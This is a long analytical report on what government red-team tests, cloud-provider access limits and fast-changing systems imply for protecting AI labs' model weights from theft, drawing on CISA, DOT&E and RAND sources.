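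The federal agency kept many of its system activity logs for only 60 to 90 days. Its defenders learned of the intrusion after five months, and by then a 90-day log no longer covered roughly the first two months. Hardware faults had left other gaps, some data sat in archives where nobody analysed it, and the agency collected so much useless data that it slowed investigators down. Poor logging is a more serious weakness for an AI lab, which might never find out whether someone had copied its model.

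In other cases the security software worked, but staff did not act on its alerts. At the operator in the November 2024 report, the software blocked a malicious file that an employee had opened, but nobody read the alert. At the government organisation, real alerts were lost among thousands of false ones, many of which the software had ranked as more serious. Analysts examined some of the real alerts but dismissed them as false because they could not work out who owned the affected system or what it did. The red team knew from reading the analysts' email that it was safe.

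CISA ran the same set of 13 provocations at both infrastructure operators. In the 2022 test, ten of them got no reaction at all. The two operators' responses to five of the events were:

| What the team did | 2022 test | November 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data outside | No reaction | Probably blocked at first; a second attempt in smaller pieces worked, and staff cut off access hours later |
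| Created administrator accounts for the whole network | No reaction | No reaction, because the alert was off |
| Used a stolen administrator account to spread | No reaction | No reaction |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Antivirus software removed it | Security software removed it |
| Simulated ransomware on staff computers | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

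Of these cases, the mock data theft at the second operator is the closest to a theft of model weights. The team got past an apparent limit on large transfers by sending the data in 100 MB pieces, and staff reacted only after it had gone. A one-terabyte file would take 10,000 such pieces, so a lab that limited the total leaving its weight storage would have far more time to notice the theft, provided it monitored that total. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the team's tools generated 8 GB of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it.

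Labs can afford to hire more and better analysts than most agencies, but many of the failures were about authority. The federal agency's security centre could not quickly change its own detection rules, because several IT teams controlled the tools. A system administrator there investigated the intrusion for weeks without the centre knowing. The government organisation had several security centres with different software and no written procedure for escalating a problem. At the water organisation, by contrast, analysts investigated, coordinated with engineers and wiped the affected machines before returning them to users. High salaries alone don't produce that coordination. A lab's fast-changing systems could make its analysts' job harder, since they will more often find machines whose owner and purpose they don't know.

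The federal agency's staff knew how to catch the particular methods their internal red team used, but CISA used different methods and got past nearly all of their defences. A lab that always hires the same testers similarly risks building defences that work only against those testers' methods.

Even a prompt response can disrupt operations. At the operator in the November 2024 report, defenders would have had to shut down a critical server to remove the red team properly, which would have taken hundreds of systems offline. A lab that has to interrupt a training run to stop an intruder has a similar reason to hesitate, and the intruder can keep copying files while the lab hesitates.

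### Risks that managers accepted

The November 2024 report describes the clearest management failure. The operator's security staff had warned that software on a web server was outdated and unsafe, and management accepted the risk. The staff then invited outsiders to look for flaws, and one of them broke in through that software. The break-in persuaded management to support a filter that could block such attacks, but the staff set it only to monitor them. CISA concluded that management had misjudged both how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do.

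The federal agency was slow to act even on a specific warning. The team told the agency's trusted agents about the unpatched web server soon after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch. At about that time, code for exploiting the flaw became public. The agency also failed to investigate the affected servers thoroughly.

Any manager has to weigh repairs against other work, and a company hurrying to release a model has a strong reason to postpone them. Some of the harm from stolen weights may also fall on people outside the company, such as those the thief uses the model to attack. A manager could therefore estimate the company's own losses correctly and still accept more risk than the public would want. Outsiders rarely see these decisions, so they don't know whether a given lab makes them badly, but the consequences of bad decisions would be at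 least as serious as at the operator.

### What comes from old equipment and government budgets

Gil Vega, who previously ran information security at the Department of Energy and now works for the software vendor Veeam, told FedTech (2025) that agencies have "IT sprawl, legacy systems and unfinished systems". We can test how far this explains CISA's results by asking whether the team in each case would still have succeeded without the old equipment.

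At the federal agency, the team could have taken over the Windows network without the Solaris servers. Those servers gave it its first way in, but it got into the Windows network separately, with a phishing email and the forgotten password file. In the test described in the November 2024 report, the team could read everyone's files on the shared drive because the operator had turned off a standard protection to accommodate several legacy systems. Without that change, this route would have failed. Some old machines there also had no monitoring software, and the team stayed on them unnoticed for the whole test. In the 2022 test, an outdated version of Windows Server let the team see which ordinary accounts had administrator rights. A newer version would have made those accounts harder to find, but they would still have had the rights.

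The two 2026 cases include weaknesses in modern cloud services. Neither organisation had applied its access rules to the accounts that software uses, and neither had a procedure for cancelling stolen login tokens, which keep a user signed in. Labs that run much of their work as automated jobs depend on these software accounts, so newer systems would not protect them from the problem.

Forgotten credentials, excessive permissions, unread alerts and divided teams are therefore general problems of large networks. Unmonitored legacy machines and settings weakened to support them are problems of old equipment, which both the government and infrastructure operators had. An AI lab should have less old equipment, although a fast-growing company can abandon a server within a year or two.

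The evidence on government budgets and purchasing is thinner. CISA did not directly blame purchasing rules for any of the findings in its 2023 and 2024 reports, and it came closest to blaming budgets when it urged managers at one infrastructure operator to give their staff enough resources. Pay is a more plausible difference between agencies and AI labs. Like the Pentagon's red teams, federal agencies often struggle to match private salaries, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). A rich AI lab would not have this problem.

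### What five cases can show

The operator in the 2022 test paid for regular penetration tests, and the red team found no easy way in through any of the operator's more than three million internet addresses. The operator's defenders still missed a three-month intrusion. This one case is enough to show that taking security seriously doesn't guarantee that an organization, including an AI lab, would notice an intrusion.

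Case reports can also be good evidence about causes, especially when something changes during the test. At the operator in the November 2024 report, the alert for new administrator accounts was off when the team first created them. Staff turned it on, the team repeated the step, and the alert appeared. At the federal agency, defenders began reviewing alerts every day and then spotted new attempts to spread. In the 2026 tests, the team used similar methods on two organisations, so their results can be compared. But any two organisations differ in many ways, so CISA's explanation that one had better procedures is plausible but unproven.

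The reports cannot show how often such failures happen. CISA could have published the same five reports whether it had taken over 30 networks in 100 tests or 95. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* comes closest to giving a rate. It says that access to Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts on a Windows network, is "not unusual" in most of CISA's tests, and that defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively are rare. Even an exact rate would mostly describe organisations that asked for a test, which may be unusually careful or may already suspect that something is wrong.

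### Cuts to CISA's testing

CISA has published few of these reports since the first in 2023, and it has lost many of the people who could produce more. In March 2025 Christopher Chenoweth, who tested systems for CISA under a contract, wrote that the government had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second red team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* reproduces his account. CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team, that it had ended contracts to remove duplicated work, and that testing continued without interruption.

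Both accounts can be true, because contractors are not CISA employees. But CISA is unlikely to have lost so many people without losing any capacity, unless much of their work was duplicated. Yearly counts of its tests would show whether capacity fell.

The rest of the agency shrank too. About 774 employees took buyouts in 2025 and nearly every senior official left, according to Axios. *CISA Hit By More Layoffs Amid Government Shutdown* (Harris, 2025) puts the total loss by mid-October at almost 1,000 people. In August 2026, five members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to study the cuts (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

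The following month CISA dropped six free assessments for infrastructure operators because of its workload, according to Geller (2026), *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*. Tatyana Bolton, who runs an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, told Geller that "severe budget cuts have forced CISA into a corner". CISA offers several kinds of assessment, so this doesn't necessarily mean fewer red-team tests. Healey (2026), *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, argues that something better must replace the free assessments. CISA has scheduled a yearlong review of its capabilities as it rebuilds, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

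CISA can legally give technical help to organisations outside the federal government, so in principle it could test an AI lab that asked. But it has already cut back its help for infrastructure operators.

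## Commercial clouds that independent testers could not fully examine

An organisation that rents computers from a cloud company also relies on that company for part of its security, an arrangement providers call shared responsibility. The customer decides who has an account, what data to store and which settings to use, such as whether a folder is open to the internet. The provider looks after the buildings and machines, the software that separates customers who share a machine, and the master identity systems, which issue the digital tokens that prove who a user is.

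The exact split depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the machine's operating system, while one that rents an email service leaves almost everything except accounts and settings to the provider. An AI lab that keeps its weights in rented storage can decide that only five engineers may read them, but it relies on the provider's software to enforce that rule.

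The lab's red team can check whether one of those engineers has left a key in a home folder, as users did at the government organisation CISA tested. It can't attack the provider's own systems without the provider's permission, the kind of permission the Pentagon has spent years asking for.

### The Pentagon's requests for access

Nextgov's *Pentagon watchdog flags cyber issues in DEOS, JRSS* (2021) reports an early warning from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. The department had a $4.4 billion contract for Microsoft Office 365 and planned to store both classified and unclassified data in commercial clouds. DOT&E was more worried about whether the new services would survive an attack than whether they would work. It said realistic tests had to include the infrastructure hosting the cloud.

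In its fiscal 2021 report, DOT&E said the Pentagon's cloud contracts did not let it independently assess vendor-owned infrastructure. The office recommended renegotiating them, according to Nextgov's *DOD's testing chief wants cloud contracts to allow for more security checks* (2022). A year later, DOT&E reported that the contracts still did not allow such assessments.

Two changes in December 2022 should have helped independent testers. The Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion and covering data at every level of classification, as Executive Gov (2023) reported. Congress also passed a defence act. According to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*, Section 1553 of the act directed the Pentagon to test commercial clouds that hold its classified data.

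In fiscal 2023, however, DOT&E wrote that "limited access to proprietary cloud infrastructure" had still prevented independent assessments, which it said both the new contracts and recent legislation required. DOT&E did not explain the delay. A contract can provide for access without specifying which machines the testers may attack or who will supervise them. The department was also still trying to combine its separate cloud contracts into one in fiscal 2024, so some older contracts may have lacked the new terms.

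The Pentagon paid four providers to build zero-trust environments, and DOT&E's assessors completed two assessments of one provider's environment in fiscal 2023. But DOT&E complained in the same chapter that it lacked access to the proprietary systems underneath these trial environments. Edwards (2024), in *DOD's Annual Weapon Test Report Details Findings on Digital Modernization Efforts*, quotes another passage in which DOT&E said that the department was not conducting realistic tests "on the commercial side of cloud environments".

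### Whether testers have since gained access

The best evidence that they have comes from a test between April and June 2024. The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a military testing organisation, attacked the cloud infrastructure of DoD365-Sec, the Pentagon's office software for its secret-level network. DOT&E approved the plan, observed the test and called it the first operational cyber assessment of a secure commercial cloud under Section 1553. The programme's managers had earlier decided to skip an assessment due before the system entered service.

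The Cyber Assessment Program chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that the Department of Defense was putting more critical data into commercial clouds "without conducting its own threat-realistic assessments" of their security, despite the law. It calls for providers to share detailed technical data about their security technology, staff and procedures, and to support independent red teams on the commercial side.

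The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The 2024 test may have covered only the Pentagon's portion of the cloud, leaving out systems that the provider runs for itself. Or it may have included some of those systems, and the chapter described the department's usual practice without mentioning the exception. The classified test report, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, presumably specifies what the test covered.

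The department's progress on the law is also unclear. DOT&E lists Section 1553 under the title "Plan for commercial cloud test and evaluation" and marks its own task complete. A completed plan does not show that the tests were done, and DOT&E was still recommending comprehensive tests of secure clouds that year.

The corresponding chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) omits that recommendation. It reports an August 2025 test of another version of the Pentagon's Microsoft software, but DOT&E had too few staff to observe the test. That version is at "Impact Level 5", a grade for sensitive but unclassified data, so testing it doesn't meet Section 1553's requirement to test clouds that hold classified data. The report's chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program no longer describes access to the providers' side as a problem, but it doesn't say that testers have obtained it.

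According to public records, the Pentagon has tested at least one secure commercial cloud, but nothing in them indicates that its red teams can routinely attack the providers' own systems. The complaint may have disappeared because the problem was solved or because a smaller office wrote a shorter report. Further changes could be harder to follow. The watchdog group POGO found that the Pentagon, citing operational security, had removed links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, although the reports themselves remained online.

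### A stolen key at Microsoft

In 2023 hackers linked to China read US officials' email by exploiting failures at Microsoft, the email provider. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts convened by the Department of Homeland Security, investigated the case and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

Exchange Online is Microsoft's cloud email service. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and the email service accepts any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for organisations' email, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks allowed it to. The hackers could therefore forge a token for an official's mailbox without knowing the official's password.

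The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and it had no automated system to warn staff about old keys that were still active. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. When the board published its report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

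A red team confined to the State Department's own accounts and settings could have found nothing wrong, because the hackers didn't need a weak password or a careless employee. The State Department still discovered the intrusion in June 2023, using detailed logs it paid extra for and an alert its own staff had written. Customers without those logs had little chance of noticing.

One intrusion is weak evidence of how often providers fail in this way. It also involved email, and an AI lab's weights may be protected by further controls. Still, cloud storage and computing also depend on identity systems, so a failure in one identity system can expose many customers.

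### Where AI labs keep their models

Some leading labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, while others belong to one. The companies' own announcements and documents describe these arrangements:

| Lab | Computing arrangements | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A commitment to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (October 2025); a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon (November 2025); a large site in Abilene, Texas, on Oracle's cloud | Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle |
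| Anthropic | Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner; access to up to one million of Google's AI chips (October 2025); a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud (November 2025); a $50 billion plan for data centres built with the company Fluidstack (November 2025) | Amazon, Google and Microsoft in their clouds |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own chips and data centres | Google, its parent company |
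| Meta | Its own data centres, plus a Louisiana site leased from a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl Capital hold 80% (October 2025) | Meta, at its own data centres |

Amazon's contract with OpenAI runs for seven years, and Anthropic expected its new sites to start opening in 2026. These arrangements are therefore a reasonable guide to late 2026, although newer deals may have changed each supplier's share.

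Control of the computers matters more for security than ownership of the building. Meta leases the Louisiana buildings, but a landlord doesn't necessarily have any access to the computers inside. A cloud company that runs the computers can have far more access.

The announcements don't reveal where a lab stores the weights of its best model, but a lab that sells its models through another company's cloud has to put a working copy there. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, says that Amazon copies each supplier's model into accounts that Amazon's staff own and operate and that the supplier cannot access. Suppliers such as Anthropic, which sells its models through Bedrock, therefore cannot inspect those accounts or send a red team into them.

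DOT&E warned in fiscal 2025 that the military's growing use of clouds had concentrated the risks of many missions on shared infrastructure. Several AI labs also share the same few providers. Microsoft and Amazon each have contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a serious failure at either could put both labs' models at risk.

### Whether clouds weaken the comparison

The government's findings may be less relevant to AI labs because the labs depend on cloud providers. Most of the published tests concerned networks that the government or an infrastructure operator ran itself. A large cloud company can afford specialists that most agencies can't, and it may patch its machines faster than a federal agency does. If so, the finding that one agency left a web server unpatched for three months, for example, would not apply to machines the provider maintains.

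This argument works well for the provider's half of the defence but poorly for the customer's, because a lab still has to manage its own accounts, keys and permissions. The cloud weaknesses found in CISA's 2026 tests, such as keys that never expire, would be just as dangerous at a lab that rented every machine it used.

Theft of secrets from a commercial cloud does much the same kind of harm to the Pentagon as to an AI lab. The Pentagon also stores secrets in clouds, and it can't undo the loss once a foreign government has learned them. This weakens the opposite argument, that the Pentagon's access problem applies even more strongly to labs because they keep their most valuable asset on systems that other companies run. The consequence for labs is certainly worse in one respect, since a stolen model is harder to recover from than a disrupted service.

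Whether the same cause is present at a lab depends on its contracts. The announcements in the table don't specify whether OpenAI or Anthropic may test a provider's systems. Customers that spend tens of billions of dollars have bargaining power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a reason to protect Anthropic's models because they have all invested in the company. But a lab would be taking a risk if it relied on its importance to a provider. The Pentagon was a large customer too, and DOT&E was still reporting limited access after the department had the right to test written into a contract.

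For Google DeepMind, the boundary that matters is between the company and independent testers. Google owns the machines, so no supplier's contract prevents it from authorising a test of every layer. But an outside tester would still need Google's permission, and Google's own red team would be judging its employer's work.

Encryption could reduce the problem for labs that rent cloud servers. A lab can encrypt stored weights with a key it controls, but ordinary machines have to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some newer chips decrypt data only inside a protected area, which makes the data harder to read for someone who controls the rest of the machine. The lab then depends on the chip's design and on its own procedure for releasing the key, and both need testing too.

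The access problem therefore applies even more strongly to a lab that has no right to test its cloud provider when that provider could read the model's weights. It applies less strongly to a lab that runs its own machines or has effective protection against its provider.

### The providers' reply

Cloud companies have good reasons to limit customers' tests. A single machine can hold several customers' data, so a tester who broke through the software separating those customers could see another customer's data. A tester might also crash the machine, and one customer can't consent to that on behalf of the rest. A provider with thousands of customers also couldn't let each of them send a red team into its identity system.

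Providers also say they do this testing themselves. *Microsoft Enterprise Cloud Red Teaming* (2014) describes staff who attack Microsoft's live infrastructure, without deliberately targeting customers' data, while other staff try to detect them. Outside auditors check the large providers against published standards, and services that hold federal data need a government security authorisation. Microsoft also lets customers test their own parts of its cloud. Customers may even try to break out of certain shared services, but they must stop and report it if they succeed.

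Microsoft had tested Exchange Online and the federal government had authorised it before the 2023 intrusion, but neither step prevented it. Independent testers might have asked why a key from 2016 still worked, or they might have spent their time elsewhere and missed it. The case is stronger evidence that a provider's assurances can be wrong than that any particular kind of test would correct them.

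Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. Microsoft later said it had moved its signing keys into specialised secure hardware that replaces them automatically. An independent test could confirm that the new system works, which would help both Microsoft and its customers. DOT&E similarly argued that realistic assessments would benefit both the Pentagon and the vendors.

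The danger to other customers is also smaller at some AI sites. If a lab rents a whole building of machines, testers can attack those machines without touching another company's data. They would still have to be careful with the identity and management systems that the site shares with the rest of the provider's cloud. The provider could build a copy of those systems for testers to attack, or let one independent team test them on behalf of all its customers. A copy would be safer, but testers could miss mistakes that exist only in the live systems, such as an old key that nobody removed.

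DOT&E proposes that the Pentagon's red teams and defenders routinely work with the provider's. That would reduce the risk of accidents, but a provider that helps choose the targets can also steer testers away from its weakest systems.

### A test that stops at the provider's boundary

Suppose a lab keeps its weights in rented cloud storage and hires a red team for eight weeks. The team starts with an ordinary employee's laptop. It may attack the lab's accounts, search its code for keys, exploit its permissions and try to copy a dummy file stored beside the weights. It may not test the provider's staff, the provider's identity system or the software that separates customers. After eight weeks, the team has not reached the dummy file.

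The result is useful evidence about the defences the lab controls. A competent team looked for forgotten keys and excessive permissions, the weaknesses that helped CISA's teams spread, and found no combination that led to the weights, though an attacker with more time could still find one. But the result provides almost no evidence about whether someone could forge a token with a stolen signing key, bribe one of the provider's administrators or break in from another customer's machine.

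Let *a* be the chance that an attacker steals the weights through the lab's side in a given year, and *b* the chance that one does so through the provider's side. If the two are independent, the chance of a theft by at least one route is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose the lab initially puts *a* at 30% and *b* at 5%, which makes the total 33.5%. After the clean result, it lowers *a* to 10%, and the total falls to 14.5%. The test was worth doing, but even if further tests brought *a* down to zero, the total would still be 5%, because none of them examined the provider. These numbers are invented, and a real lab would find *b* especially hard to estimate because it has so little evidence about the provider's side.

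The lab can learn more without crossing the boundary by simulating a failure on the other side. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) describes a Pentagon guidebook with a separate appendix on testing systems that use commercial clouds. In the paper's worked example, testers of an invented system for managing emergency vehicles simulate an attacker who has stolen cloud credentials. DOT&E similarly recommends giving red teams immediate access to target networks so that they don't use up scarce time breaking in.

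The AI lab could issue its red team a valid token for an engineer who is allowed to read the weights, without telling the staff who watch for intrusions. The team would then try to copy the dummy file. If the staff notice and cut off the transfer, the lab has some protection against a forged token, whatever mistake by the provider made the forgery possible. If they don't, the lab can limit transfers or require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights.

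The simulation can't cover every failure. A forged token may leave a record in the customer's logs, as it did at the State Department, but an intruder who controls the underlying machine could read the weights from its memory without leaving any record the lab can see. To find out whether that is possible, someone would have to test the provider's systems.

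## Test schedules and how quickly the tested systems change

When a lab runs a test with a stolen token, it learns how well its alerts and transfer limits worked that week. If it moves its weights to another provider a month later, it can no longer rely on the result. Because labs change their systems quickly, they need to know how long a test result stays valid and whether findings from government systems, which change more slowly, were ever likely to apply to them.

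### How fast the Pentagon's own systems change

The F-22 fighter shows that test results can go out of date even when a system changes fairly slowly. The Air Force upgrades the aircraft every 12 to 18 months, according to DOT&E's *F-22A* chapter for fiscal 2025. DOT&E published its classified report on Release 3 in February 2025, the same month it observed flight tests of Release 4. Testers investigated Release 4's cyber vulnerabilities in a St. Louis laboratory that May, and DOT&E planned to report on the release five to ten months later. Developers were already working on Release 5. A penetration test on the aircraft itself, planned for April 2025, did not take place because of scheduling conflicts.

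The F-22 programme once aimed to deliver software much faster. The F-22 was the first weapon system to adopt agile development, in which programmers release small pieces of software often. According to an audit described by FlightGlobal, the programme divided its work into pieces it could deliver every 12 to 14 weeks.

Some of the Pentagon's software changes too quickly for its testers. US Cyber Command is assembling six components for cyber operations and training, each with its own release schedule. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* chapter for fiscal 2025 describes the armed services' test agencies as "unable to react to the constantly evolving demands" of such programmes. The services therefore keep fielding software without enough testing. Some components had cyber tests that year, but nobody ran an operational test of all six together. DOT&E had recommended a regular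 test schedule in its two previous annual reports.

Weapons hardware changes much more slowly. In 2026 GAO reported that a major programme was expected to take more than 12 years to deliver its first capability. But these programmes depend on software more than ever, and GAO (2025) concluded that the Pentagon needs repeated rounds of development and testing to deliver such weapons quickly. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* goes further, envisaging forces that reconfigure their weapons during a conflict. AI labs therefore change their systems much faster than the military changes its ships, but the difference from Cyber Command's pace is smaller.

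### What changes at an AI lab

The labs' announcements give some idea of how quickly their systems change. In October and November 2025, Anthropic announced three large computing deals and OpenAI announced two. A red team that finished that September might have tested none of these arrangements. Each new supplier can bring new accounts, a new way of storing keys and another group of people running the machines.

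Engineers also have to adapt the software for training models and answering customers' requests to new chips, so the code around the weights changes too. Developers keep improving models after the initial training, and each improved version is another set of weights to protect.

Labs also use AI agents to write and run code, which requires giving the agents access rights. A team that starts 50 agents could add 50 users of its code in a morning without hiring anyone. Those agents can then rewrite software that a red team examined the week before.

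These examples aren't enough to calculate a rate of change. Labs announce new models and data centres, but they rarely publish how often they change the networks and permissions that protect their weights.

### A simple model of how results age

Suppose a red team tests every component of a lab's network, and the lab then changes a share *c* of the components each month, chosen at random. After *t* months, the share still as tested is

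(1 − c)^t

The monthly rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any lab:

| Time since the test | Share still as tested if *c* is 2% | Share still as tested if *c* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 53% |
| 12 months | 78% | 28% |
| 24 months | 62% | 8% |

At the faster rate, a report that took six months to write would describe a network that was already almost half different.

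The model's main flaw is that it treats all components as equally important. A lab could replace 200 laptops without affecting the result much, but changing one rule about who can read the weights could invalidate it.

A more useful calculation counts the changes that might open a new route to the weights. If a lab makes *N* changes, and each independently has a chance *q* of opening a route, the chance of at least one new route is

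1 − (1 − q)^N

If a lab has 500 components and *q* is 1 in 1,000, changing 2% of the components a month means about 120 changes a year and about an 11% chance of a new route. At 10% a month, the lab makes 600 changes and the chance is about 45%. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how a clean test result can lose its value through changes that each look harmless. The lab can reduce *q* by reviewing changes to access rules more carefully, without slowing down to reduce *N*.

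### Findings that expire and findings that last

Findings about specific software flaws usually go out of date fastest. If a red team gets in through an outdated web server, the finding applies only until someone installs the patch. Flaws remain until someone repairs them, as GAO's review shows, but a lab that often replaces its software would probably make most findings of this kind obsolete within months, so a list of specific flaws from old government tests would be of little use to it.

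Findings about how people work should last longer, because the same people usually set up the replacement system. An engineer who gives every new program access to a whole storage folder may well do it again on the next cloud. Government tests offer some support. Military commands struggled to limit users' access two years running, and CISA's team found a default password in 2026, years after the weapons tests that GAO reviewed had found the same problem. The password cases come from different organisations, so they are evidence that the habit is common, but not that any one organisation kept it for years.

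Habits can also change quickly, as when staff at one infrastructure operator switched on a missing alert during CISA's test. A lab that doubles its staff in a year may acquire new habits along with the new people. Even the longer-lasting findings therefore need checking, though the checks can be much smaller than a full red-team test:

| Finding | What would end it | A quick way to check |
|---|---|---|
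| One version of a program has a flaw | A patch or a replacement | Scan for the flaw after each release |
| Engineers grant more access than a job needs | A stricter approval rule that staff follow | Examine a sample of last month's approvals |
| Known flaws wait months for repair | Managers give people time to fix them | Count the flaws still open from the last test |
| Nobody reads the alerts | New staff or procedures | Set off an alert without warning and time the response |

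The difference in how quickly the systems change therefore matters a great deal for specific flaws but much less for access, repair and monitoring. Most of what labs could learn from the Pentagon's and CISA's tests concerns those three areas.

### Whether fast change helps the defenders

A lab's fast pace may well make it safer. Software can build many modern servers automatically from stored instructions, so engineers can wipe a thousand of them and rebuild them with a patch already installed. An intruder hiding on one of those servers would then have to break in again. A lab that can patch all its machines in an afternoon avoids one cause of the government's slow repairs.

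How much rebuilding a server helps depends on what the intruder has already taken or changed. Rebuilding doesn't cancel a stolen password or retrieve weights that someone has copied. If the intruder has altered the build recipe, every rebuild reinstalls the intruder's code.

The Pentagon's manual for testers, *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), addresses this last danger. It requires tests of how well the "software factory" (the tools, scripts and environments that turn code into finished software) is defended against realistic threats, especially when the factory connects to a system in use. DOT&E also recommended cyber assessments of software factories and supply chains in fiscal 2025. The idea suits an AI lab well, because the same factory may produce the next hundred versions, so a test of it should stay useful for longer than a test of any one program.

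Quick repairs can also cause new problems. Defense News reported on a plan to update the F-35 fighter's software every six months, which left little time for testing. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester found that changes meant to add features or fix deficiencies often made the software less stable or harmed other functions. That finding was about the aircraft's performance rather than its security, but a hurried change to a lab's access rules could cause similar problems.

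Even in a fast-moving lab, some systems change slowly. Engineers may rebuild their main service every week but forget an old experiment still running on a server. CISA's red team hid on forgotten machines like this at one infrastructure operator. The model doesn't capture this uneven pace because it spreads changes at random, while real changes tend to fall repeatedly on the same busy components.

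### The Pentagon's move to earlier and continuous testing

The Pentagon has rewritten its policies to keep up with faster software. Its 2024 manual tells testers to match their schedule to the developers' releases, automate as much testing as possible and streamline their reports so they are ready in time. Testers also have to check that a programme can return to an earlier version if an update fails.

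In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework, the process by which systems get an authorisation to operate. GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms* describes the change as a move from "snapshot-in-time" assessments to continuous, automated monitoring. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, asked whether it was worth having 18 people sign off on a project. She preferred to spend the money on monitoring tools and continuous fixes.

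Automated monitoring can cover far more machines than a red team and can spot an outdated program within minutes. But it mostly finds what it was set up to detect, so it can miss an attack route that combines several small weaknesses, as an audit can. Someone also has to act on what it finds. George Lamb, a Pentagon official, told a conference that the department puts insecure software into use "all the time". He said one of its programmes scans the software and attaches caveats but doesn't stop it from being used.

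The Pentagon has kept human testers as well. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February, requires cyber testing before every authorisation decision in a system's life. Testing starts as early as the research and prototype stages. The manual still ties these decisions to the Risk Management Framework, which suggests the department had not finished replacing it.

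The manual also lists 11 kinds of change that testers should assess for new risks. Some are changes to the system, such as a software release, a redesigned network or a new component. Others involve suppliers or the software factory. Four are changes outside the system: new threats, newly identified vulnerabilities, new routes of attack and new methods of using them. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the system stays the same, a possibility missing from the simple model. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering says that systems already in service need cyber testing when their software, hardware or mission changes.

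It is too early to judge these policies by their results. In fiscal 2025, which ended before the newest manual took effect, DOT&E rated the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, a share similar to that of earlier years. One reason for the shortfalls was that some tested systems did not represent the ones in the field. The policies also allow delay, because the Department of War's manual lets a software programme set its own pace for the required activities after its first release. A programme short of time may choose to space them out.

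### When an AI lab should test

Important changes should trigger most of a lab's tests. The lab knows in advance when it will add a cloud provider, open a data centre or give AI agents access to training code, so it can test each arrangement before the weights or the agents arrive. Instead of repeating a full campaign, a team could spend a week trying to reach a dummy file at the new site. Automated checks can cover the routine changes in between. To know what has changed, the lab needs a record of what the last team tested. Under the Pentagon's 2026 manual, testers report the versions, settings and connections they found.

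This approach fails when nobody recognises that a change is important. The operator that trusted a whole block of cloud addresses may have considered this a minor setting. Small changes also accumulate, as in the example with 600 changes a year. A lab therefore still needs a broad test at fixed intervals, probably at least once a year, in which the red team can look anywhere. A campaign of several months, like the Pentagon's persistent cyber operations, would suit this because the team could watch how staff set up new systems.

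DOT&E recommended a similar mixture for the software used in the Air Force's air operations centres. In fiscal 2024, it called for a dedicated, independent test of the established version every year, and for testers to frequently observe the development of a newer, continuously updated version. But the newer version had not yet had a dedicated operational test at any site. A lab that relied on continuous checks could similarly keep putting off the broad test.

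The F-22's cancelled penetration test shows how easily a busy schedule can displace planned testing. A lab about to release a model would also have a strong reason to postpone a test. It could counter that pressure by refusing to move weights to a new site until the red team has tested the site. Delaying the test would then delay the move.

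## Threat analyses of AI labs and the problem of one stealable asset

A lab that has decided when to test its defences must also decide which attackers to test them against. Defences that stop a lone criminal may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, so a clean test result means little unless the lab knows which attackers the testers could imitate. Four expert analyses published since 2024 address this problem, all using the same scale.

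### Grades of attacker and defence

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) set out how a lab could protect its weights from theft. RAND grades operations instead of organisations, because the same hacking group may put far more effort into one target than another. It calls the grades operational capacities:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
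|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-backed groups |
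| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have much less money and skill but already have access. Attackers in the top two grades have a state's help, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but run only a handful at OC5.

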